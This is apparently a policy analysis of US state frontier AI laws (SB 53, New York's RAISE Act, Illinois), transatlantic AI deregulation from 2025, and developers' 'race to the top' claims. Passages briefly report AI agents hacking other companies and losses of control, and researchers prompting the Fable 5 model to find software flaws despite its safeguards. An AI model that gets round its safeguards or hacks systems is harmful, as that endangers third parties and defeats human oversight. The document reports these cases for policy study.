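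Of the leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based in or near San Francisco, while Microsoft and Amazon are based in Washington State. xAI has long had offices in Palo Alto, but its parent, SpaceX, is based in Texas. Google DeepMind is based in London, Mistral in Paris, DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou, and Moonshot in Beijing. The location of their headquarters therefore gives California power over four of the most important developers, but it has much less of this power over the others.

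### The threat to leave

OpenAI gave the best-known warning about SB 1047 in August 2024, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that the bill covered any developer doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. Anthropic had asked for amendments, and after Wiener made many of them, it concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. According to StateScoop, critics of SB 53 later gave a warning similar to OpenAI's.

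OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all kept their headquarters in California since SB 53 passed. The most prominent technology companies to leave around that time were Elon Musk's. In July 2024 he announced that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters to Texas, but he blamed a California law on whether schools must tell parents about a child's gender identity. The following month he said California should probably pass SB 1047. The fact that the four companies stayed is weak evidence of how developers would respond to stricter rules, because SB 53 requires so little that few would have had reason to move.

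Research on talent clusters helps explain why moving is difficult. The Berkeley economist Enrico Moretti found in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021) that inventors produced more patents after moving to cities with more inventors in their field. A developer that leaves San Francisco may therefore lose some of its researchers' productivity even if they all agree to go. They may well not agree, since a researcher who doesn't want to move to Texas can join a local competitor. California generally refuses to enforce contracts that would prevent this. The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule helped Silicon Valley outgrow the rival technology cluster near Boston, because engineers carried knowledge from one firm to the next.

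AI venture funding is more concentrated in California than AI jobs are. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) reports that Bay Area companies received more than half of the world's venture funding for AI start-ups in 2024. But California had only 15.7% of US job postings in AI, ahead of Texas with 8.8%. Companies can hire people for many kinds of AI work elsewhere, but they probably can't find enough of the few who know how to train a frontier model.

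Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees in San Francisco and decides to move to Texas. If 1,600 agree to go, at a cost of $100,000 each, the company spends $160 million. If the other 400 resign and each costs $500,000 to replace, it spends another $200 million. If complying with SB 53 costs $10 million a year, the $360 million move would take 36 years to pay for itself, even if it freed the company from every duty. (These figures are invented, and they leave out any loss of productivity.)

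A much stricter rule could reverse the result. If California delayed a flagship model by three months, a large developer might lose more than $360 million in one year. The developer could also avoid most of the moving costs by transferring only the affected project to an office in another state. The threat to leave is therefore weak against disclosure rules but more credible against rules that restrict what developers may build.

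### If a developer moves but keeps selling

As written, SB 53 would still cover a developer that left California, because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power used to train a model and doesn't mention where the company or the model is. New York's RAISE Act covers only models that a company develops or operates at least partly in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that this limit could help the New York law survive a constitutional challenge over its burden on interstate commerce.

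A developer that moved to Texas but kept its Californian customers would probably still have to publish its framework and report incidents. Its sales would give California's courts a basis for hearing a case, and the Supreme Court's pork ruling allows a state to set some conditions on how goods sold there are produced. California would find it harder to question staff or search for records that the company had left out of its reports. The state's whistleblower protections might not help an employee who worked entirely in Texas.

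A developer that gave up its Californian offices and customers would be largely out of the state's reach, despite the broad definition. Having its headquarters in California makes the law easier to enforce against a company, but moving elsewhere wouldn't free it from the law if it kept its Californian customers.

### New York and Illinois follow

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, the bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum penalties by 90% and adopted most of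 California's definitions. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect".

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the other two laws, but adds mandatory audits and more protection for whistleblowers. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the act takes effect in January 2027 and the audit requirement starts a year later.

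| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a frontier model | 10²⁶ calculations | Same | Same |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, according to CSIS |
| Deadline if lives are in danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours, according to CSIS |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Higher for later violations |
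| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

The three laws have the same core, and each later one is stricter than California's on some points. New York's has a shorter deadline and higher penalties, and lets the state's financial regulator write further rules. But California's example made New York's law much weaker than the bill its legislature had passed. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with other states moving quickly towards disclosure once California had settled on it. New York copied California partly by weakening its own proposal, whereas in the older California effect, states that copied California's car rules ended up with stricter rules than the federal standard.

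A Massachusetts bill uses California's thresholds. Michigan's bill would require outside audits and apply to developers that spend $100 million on computing in a year, even if a single model cost them as little as $5 million. CSIS thinks the Michigan bill may lose its tougher provisions as it advances. In Congress, a draft bill from June 2026 would combine similar duties with a three-year block on state laws about AI development.

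Developers pushed for California's rules to align with EU and federal ones, although nobody has shown how much their lobbying influenced each amendment. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 includes a narrower version of this idea, letting developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Brookings reports that Google and OpenAI did not oppose the law but stressed the need for federal rules that would override differing state ones. Industry also fought compulsory audits, which New York removed from its bill.

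Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act 13 days before SB 53 took effect. This timing suggests that New York was not responding to changes SB 53 had caused in company practice, and there were no results from California to learn from. CSIS attributes the similarity of frontier AI laws largely to the same experts, campaigners and companies helping to draft them. The computing threshold in all three laws came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. California provided the agreed text, and companies' dislike of differing rules gave New York a reason to adopt it, but this is closer to imitation than to trade-driven trading up.

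### The first year

Companies have published the documents SB 53 requires, at least in the best-known cases. Anthropic released a compliance framework in December 2025, before the law took effect, and OpenAI followed in May 2026 with the combined framework it also uses for the EU. It is harder to check whether companies follow their frameworks than whether they have published them.

A developer that writes its own safety rules can benefit from unclear drafting. In February 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. If a court accepted that reading, OpenAI would not have violated its framework.

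The public does not know how many incidents developers have reported, because SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must start producing anonymous summaries of them in January 2027. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued in September, recounts the state's record on AI at length but mentions no lawsuit or penalty under SB 53. The attorney general could be investigating a company without having announced it.

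In November, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 was a critical first step but that California still had to settle basic questions, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also thought the state needed better ways to evaluate models and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

### Did SB 53 only write down existing practice?

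The legislature conceded part of this criticism in the law's findings, which state that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Anthropic endorsed the bill and noted that it largely matched what the company already did. KQED reported the signing under the headline *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Newsom himself said that the law "does a little, not enough", as quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

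Turning a voluntary practice into law can still change it. Before 2026 a developer could ignore its framework or quietly delete it, and the main consequence was embarrassment. Now it must give reasons for material changes, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it violates its framework or misleads the public about it. The duties to report on internal use and to protect whistleblowers also go beyond what most companies had promised. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

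However, the law may give developers a reason to promise less. If a company promises to have outside experts test every model, then skips a test to meet a launch date, it has broken its framework and could face a penalty. A company that promises only to consider outside testing where appropriate, and never does any, has probably complied. A legal minimum for testing would remove this advantage, but SB 53 doesn't set one.

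Existing practice was also weaker than companies' documents suggested. In a 2025 index cited by CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. SaferAI, another nonprofit, gave the highest-rated company 34% for the maturity of its risk management. A law that made every developer do what the most careful ones claimed to do would therefore change practice. But Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

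### Audits, shutdown powers and a new governor

California began to address verification in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws on auditing. SB 813 sets up a system for approving independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, as CIO Dive explains. Assessment under SB 813 is voluntary for developers. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it the first law of its kind in the country in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state to pass one, after Connecticut and Virginia.

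Nine days later Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, citing AI agents that had hacked other companies and people who had apparently tried to use AI to make biological weapons. The order told officials to publish the criteria for independent verifiers by May 2027. It also asked them to study four changes to the law:

- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' laboratories for periodic audits;
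- having verifiers check safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a tested "kill switch" for frontier models;
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover recent losses of control.

The last item suggests that some of the year's most serious incidents fell outside SB 53's reporting duty. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) observed that the kill switch was part of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. CSIS's analysis, completed in June, concluded that the idea no longer had much support.

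The recommendations that followed in November went further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state itself should set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and use. It should also be able to order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI systems that design their own successors. These measures would restrict what developers do, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to explain what they have chosen to do.

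None of this is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom planned another order for the second week of December to help agencies prepare for bills that four lawmakers had drafted. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, fuller incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

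Placing auditors inside laboratories would use California's power over developers based there much more than SB 53 does. The auditors could examine security logs and unreleased models, which customers don't see. But they would have direct access only to work done in California, so a developer could move its most sensitive research to another state. To prevent that, California could make independent audits a condition of selling there, wherever the research took place, and rely on its market to make developers accept them.

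## The loosening of AI policy in the US, UK and EU from 2025

While California was adding to its frontier AI law in 2026, the Trump administration was trying to stop states from passing such laws. From January 2025 the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU dropped, postponed or attacked rules on AI, often saying they needed to compete. A race to the bottom could explain this, but governments can also loosen their rules at about the same time for other reasons.

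| Date | Place | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | US | President Trump revokes President Biden's AI order |
| 11 February 2025 | US, UK | Both decline to sign the Paris declaration on AI |
| 11 February 2025 | EU | The Commission announces the withdrawal of its AI liability directive |
| 14 February 2025 | UK | The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| 1 July 2025 | US | The Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws, 99–1 |
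| 19 November 2025 | EU | The Commission proposes to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules |
| 11 December 2025 | US | Trump orders a campaign against state AI laws |

### Washington turns against state laws

Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to give the federal government their safety test results. Trump revoked it and three days later signed a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which promised to "solidify our position as the global leader in AI". The OECD (2026) describes the change as a fundamental reorientation from managing risks to removing regulatory barriers.

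This left most new AI rules to the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China, as Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about losing state protections for children and musicians. She moved to strike the ban from the bill, and all but one senator agreed. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) wrote soon afterwards in *The State of State AI Law* that state legislators saw a chance to shape AI policy for everyone, not only their own citizens.

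Trump tried again in December with an executive order, published in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It describes "a race with adversaries for supremacy" and says American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win it. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits, money and federal agencies:

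- A litigation task force in the Justice Department challenges state AI laws in court. The attorney general announced it in a memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026).
- The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws, and states on the list lose some federal broadband money.
- Other agencies consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.
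- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.
- White House advisers draft a preemption law for Congress, which must spare state rules on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI.

The disclosure standard could do the most damage to laws like California's SB 53, which mainly require developers to publish and report information. But states need no federal permission to pass AI laws, whereas California's car rules depended on a waiver that Congress could cancel, so the administration must persuade judges or Congress to override them. Its complaint that states regulate beyond their borders resembles an argument the Supreme Court rejected in 2023, in a case brought by pork producers.

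The federal campaign to stop state AI laws is poor evidence of a race to the bottom between states. If states had been competing for developers by offering lax rules, they would have loosened their laws themselves, and the federal government would have had little to stop.

### Britain waits and Brussels postpones

Labour won office in Britain in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. On 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration, Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it. At the Paris summit in February, about 60 countries backed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain declined to sign. Officials said the text was not clear enough in practical terms about global governance and dealt too little with national security. Three days later, the government renamed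 its AI Safety Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The UK's promised AI bill did not appear in 2025. In February of that year, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it to align with the Trump administration, and that they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

The delay probably matters more than the new name, because without the bill the institute depends on developers to cooperate voluntarily. The institute still tests models for dangerous abilities under its new name. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists it among the organisations that spent thousands of hours attacking that model's safeguards before release.

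The European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. For example, courts could sometimes have presumed that a company's breach of its legal duties caused the harm. The Commission said it was withdrawing the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement on it. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told the Financial Times that the EU was cutting rules to become more competitive, not because of American pressure.

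The November proposal, an omnibus that amends several laws at once, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Xinhua reports that these duties now start in December 2027 for certain systems and in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, so makers of hiring software, for instance, gained 16 months and makers of AI components for toys gained 12. The Commission argued that companies could not sensibly comply until standards bodies had finished the technical standards.

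### What would show downward competition

Three kinds of evidence would suggest that governments loosened their rules to attract or keep AI companies: officials citing another government's laxer rules as a reason, firms making credible threats to leave, or one government's changes following a rival's and covering the same ground.

Officials talked constantly about rivals, but more about their technology than about their rules. Trump's December order contains no claim that China regulates AI less. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance, quoted by Abiri, warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". His warning was about stifling companies rather than losing them to other countries. In its April 2025 action plan, the Commission aimed to make the EU a global leader in AI. Of the three governments, only the British one reportedly worried that its rules would lead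 companies to choose another country.

Companies rarely threatened to leave the EU, and their threats were not very credible. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no such plans. The EU adopted the Act anyway, and OpenAI later signed its Code of Practice. Withholding a product is a more believable threat, and Meta and Apple have both withheld products from the EU. But GovAI's study of model releases found that delays in Europe became less common over time, so the EU was not loosening its rules in response to a growing number of withheld products.

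The order of events does not show whether the three governments loosened their policies in response to one another. The Commission announced the liability directive's withdrawal on the day that Vance spoke in Paris, so his speech cannot have caused it, although European officials had known since November 2024 that Trump would return. Britain renamed its institute almost four months before the United States renamed its own. The three governments also loosened different things, whereas a race over one set of rules should have produced more similar changes. The US government attacked state laws, the EU postponed duties on particular uses of AI, and the UK government failed to introduce a law it had promised.

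### Four other explanations

Each of the main alternatives predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Change of government | A new leader reverses a predecessor's policies soon after taking office |
| Lobbying | Governments relax the rules that companies complain about most |
| US trade pressure | Allies relax the rules that Washington attacks |
| Rivalry with China | Governments remove rules that slow developers, but restrict access when they fear a rival could exploit a model |

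A change of government explains the end of Biden's order, which Trump had promised to revoke during his campaign. It does not explain Britain's delay, since the same Labour government promised the bill and then postponed it. In the EU, Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act and when it postponed part of the Act, although the 2024 elections had moved the European Parliament to the right.

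In July 2025 more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, lobbied the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. A spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules, which was part of what the companies had asked for. Lobbying is hard to separate from regulatory competition because a lobbyist's best argument is often that business will go elsewhere.

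The Trump administration also pressed allies to deregulate, as Abiri describes. On 24 November 2025, five days after the omnibus proposal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked relief from steel tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules, though he was concerned mainly with its laws on large online platforms. A government that changes its law to avoid tariffs is responding to coercion, even if the new law resembles one designed to attract investment.

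Rivalry with China best explains why Washington attacked state safety laws in 2025 and then restricted foreign customers' use of two American models in June 2026. Competition for investment explains only the attack on state laws, because preventing foreign customers from using a product is unlikely to attract the company that makes it.

### Does loosening help a country win?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri argues that countries which give up safety rules to win the AI race make themselves less safe. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it assumes that a lead gained through looser rules will last, that rules slow developers considerably, and that the extra speed makes the country more secure.

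Abiri rejects all three. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a lead gained through looser rules would soon disappear. He also argues that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty. On security, he expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier in the near term, to spread the ability to make biological weapons later, and eventually to produce AI systems that people cannot control.

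Abiri's point about short leads is less decisive than it seems. If a country is two months ahead, a rule that delays its developers by three months puts it behind, so a government that cares above all about being first has more reason to fear delay when its lead is small. Abiri would answer that a two-month lead is worth little, but that depends on what the country could do in that time, for example with a model that finds flaws in military software faster than any other. His evidence on innovation is also limited because, as he acknowledges, much of the research concerns environmental rules. We cannot infer what pre-release testing costs a frontier developer from the finding that those rules had little effect on competitiveness.

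Abiri's account also implies different payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma between governments. If lax AI rules do enough harm to the country that adopts them, its government is better off staying strict whatever its rival does, and a better understanding of its own interests would help it more than a treaty would. But a treaty would still matter for harm that crosses borders, since a pathogen designed with a Chinese model could kill Americans no matter how strict American law was.

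Other critics think the early rules were premature. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) favours light regulation that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. The AI Act's history gives this view some support. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models later. The high-risk duties would also have started before companies had standards explaining how to meet them.

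Suppose a company would spend a hypothetical €1 million on complying in 2026, with an even chance that later standards would force it to redo half the work. Waiting for the standards would save it €250,000 on average, but would leave people whom its hiring software wrongly rejects without the Act's protection for another 16 months. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how many people the software harms, but the expected saving is at least a reason to postpone a particular rule until the standards are ready. It would not justify stopping every US state from enforcing its AI laws for ten years.

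### Rules that took effect anyway

The EU kept to its timetable for general-purpose models. Xinhua reports that enforcement began in August 2026 and that other duties took effect the same day, including requirements to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and to label deepfakes.

The Commission chose to postpone the high-risk rules but keep the duties for the most advanced models. Those duties fall mainly on American frontier developers, whereas the high-risk rules also burden many European businesses. If the Commission had mainly wanted to attract frontier developers or please Washington, it would more likely have relaxed the duties for advanced models first. Its choice fits better with pressure from European industry and unfinished standards.

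US states also kept legislating. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reports that by June 2026 state lawmakers, including some Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. Illinois legislators passed their frontier AI bill almost unanimously. When asked about Trump's threats, the bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said of her state, "we're pretty independent". Law360's *State Privacy & AI Watch* reports that Connecticut also passed an AI law.

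These laws are narrower than some that states attempted earlier. ABC News notes that lawmakers retreated from broad bills, including some that would have held developers responsible for biased systems, after governors called the bills too onerous. Fear of losing the industry may have influenced those governors. But the number of bills rose, whereas a race to the bottom should have reduced the number of new laws.

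### The litigation task force's first year

The Justice Department first intervened against Colorado, over a law requiring developers and users of AI to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in areas such as hiring. xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, and the department joined the case on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* says the intervention was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the December order. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the government claimed that the law itself compelled discrimination by race and sex, and so violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

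Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon, who accused Colorado of forcing companies to build "woke DEI ideology" into their products. Her objection was ideological and had little to do with whether firms would leave the state.

The news site AlgeriaTech reports that on 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement of Colorado's law after a joint request, so the suspension was not a ruling on whether the law was valid. AI Law Tracker now gives the law's starting date as 1 January 2027. Colorado had already postponed the law once, in August 2025, before the federal task force existed, so the lawsuit explains at most part of the delay.

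The administration next backed a challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that "nudify" people by creating realistic images of their intimate parts. The ban carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued five days before it took effect on 1 August, and the Justice Department filed in support of the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). He also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). xAI has appealed.

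Neither case concerned a frontier safety law, and neither judge's order decided whether the state law was constitutional. The task force may still have discouraged some legislators, but it hasn't established that states lack the power to regulate AI developers.

### Congress considers a trade

A federal law could preempt state laws much more effectively than lawsuits can. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years in return for national duties, including audits and whistleblower protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that states could still regulate how people use AI. State attorneys general could enforce the new federal duties.

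The federal draft would be stricter than SB 53 in some ways. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while the draft would allow up to $1 million per day. A developer that broke a duty for 30 days could owe up to $30 million under the federal rule, but only up to $1 million in California if a court counted the 30 days as one violation. Preemption therefore doesn't always lower standards immediately. Its effect depends on how strict the national rule is and whether Congress updates it.

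Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticised the draft for turning a floor under state laws into a federal ceiling. States would have to wait until the three years ended to respond to a new danger in how developers build models. The draft would also suspend a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Later House bills would instead keep stronger state laws in force.

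Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027, which changes what Congress is likely to pass. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, which Smith sees as a response to the political change. Londono points out that Trump, whose administration prefers light regulation, could still veto a strict federal law. He will also find it harder to get a Democratic Congress to override state laws.

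### Washington takes two models offline

The Trump administration restricted a frontier model despite its dislike of regulation. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new models. A week later, Anthropic released two versions of its latest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted cybersecurity partners.

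On 12 June the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

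Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic promised officials early access to future models and computing power for government testing.

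The order's effects went far beyond its wording because Anthropic could not quickly separate American from foreign users. This is another case of non-divisibility, but the rule came from the developer's own government and did not depend on market access. The new filter also applied to every Fable 5 user, so customers in Vienna and São Paulo got a safeguard that American officials had demanded.

The episode also shows the risk of strict controls without clear law. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in statute. The first letter about the order gave no details of the danger. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A watchdog group later sued for information about what it called a "secret de facto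 regulatory regime" for frontier models (Law360, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

Anthropic had other reasons to cooperate. It relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a company whose products the government might switch off (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

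### Austria offers stable law

The shutdown alarmed European politicians, and Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to Virkkunen proposing that the EU explore bringing Anthropic to Europe. Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) quotes his offer of "legal certainty, market access, capital" and a set of values that would suit the company. He complained that the cut-off had deprived a market of 450 million people of new technology overnight, according to The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*.

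Pröll was openly trying to attract a frontier developer through law, but he offered predictability rather than laxer rules. Predictability is also part of Delaware's appeal to companies. If developers valued it enough, governments could compete for them without lowering safety standards.

The offer was vague, however. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) notes that Pröll did not say whether he wanted a subsidiary, an investment or something looser. The Commission had not replied publicly when the article appeared on 29 June. The United States lifted its controls a day later, which removed the immediate reason to move.

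Moving might not have protected Anthropic anyway. Toma (2026) says in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* that the US accounts for roughly three-quarters of the world's frontier AI computing and that American companies supply about 70% of Europe's cloud market. A developer with headquarters in Vienna would probably still need American chips and data centres, so Washington could put pressure on it. The EU had proposed tripling its data-centre capacity over five to seven years, but that is a long time for a frontier developer to wait.

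Other Europeans drew a different lesson from the shutdown. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised the UK for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). An American restriction could therefore strengthen the case for looser rules in Britain, as ministers try to build a domestic industry.

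### Which episodes fit a race to the bottom

| Episode | Judgment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Biden's order | Does not fit | A new president kept a campaign promise |
| Britain's new institute name and refusal to sign in Paris | Does not fit well | Neither changed developers' legal duties |
| Britain's delayed bill | Closest fit | Ministers reportedly feared losing AI companies |
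| Withdrawal of the EU liability directive | Cannot be told apart | Competitiveness, deadlock and lobbying all point the same way |
| Postponement of the EU's high-risk rules | Cannot be told apart | Unfinished standards gave the Commission an independent reason |
| Federal campaign against state laws | Does not fit as a race between states | States went on passing laws |
| US controls on Anthropic's models | Opposite | The government restricted a domestic developer |
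| Austria's offer | Competition, but not downward | It advertised stable law |

Britain's delayed bill best fits regulatory competition, because the reported motive matches the definition and developers can offer British users a model without basing themselves there. But the same report said that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration. They may have delayed the bill because they feared losing investment to a less regulated United States, or because they wanted to avoid a quarrel with an important ally.

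A federal safety law in the United States would help show why ministers held the bill back. If they feared losing companies to a less regulated country, they should find the bill easier to pass once developers face similar duties in the United States. If they mainly wanted to please the president, the bill's prospects would depend more on whether he signed the American law willingly or Congress overrode his veto.

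## AI companies' claim to be in a race to the top

When governments postpone safety rules, safety depends more on what developers choose to do. Anthropic has long hoped that competition would make those choices safer through what it calls a "race to the top". In its account, one company publicly adopts a safety practice, and customers, staff, the public or regulators then press its rivals to match it.

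### What Anthropic means by the phrase

Anthropic's main example is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the safety framework it first published in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped other developers would introduce similar policies, which might become voluntary standards or shape AI laws. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasts a race to the top, in which companies compete to build safer systems, with a race to the bottom, in which they compete to release products quickly without worrying about the risks.

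In political economy, a race to the top requires that being stricter bring a gain. Anthropic uses the term more broadly, to include cases where a rival copies a practice because it found the example persuasive or because a government asked. If a safeguard becomes expensive, a developer that profits from it has a reason to keep it, while one that copied it out of goodwill may drop it when competition gets harder.

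Anthropic's best evidence is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the RSP. But governments were asking for such documents at the same time. Britain requested them before its AI safety summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit the following May, 16 companies promised to publish them. The timing therefore doesn't show how much of the change was due to competition.

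### Who would reward a safer developer?

Competition can raise safety only if someone can see which developers follow a practice, prefers those that do, and has enough influence to make the others notice.

| Who might reward safety | What they can observe | What a careless developer could lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | The model's answers and published documents | Sales | A severe accident would mostly hurt other people |
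| Staff | Their own employer's tests and security | Skilled researchers | They know much less about rival companies |
| The public | News reports and known incidents | Goodwill | People may blame the whole industry for one company's accident |
| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand | Permission to sell, or lenient treatment | They need a law and enough inspectors |

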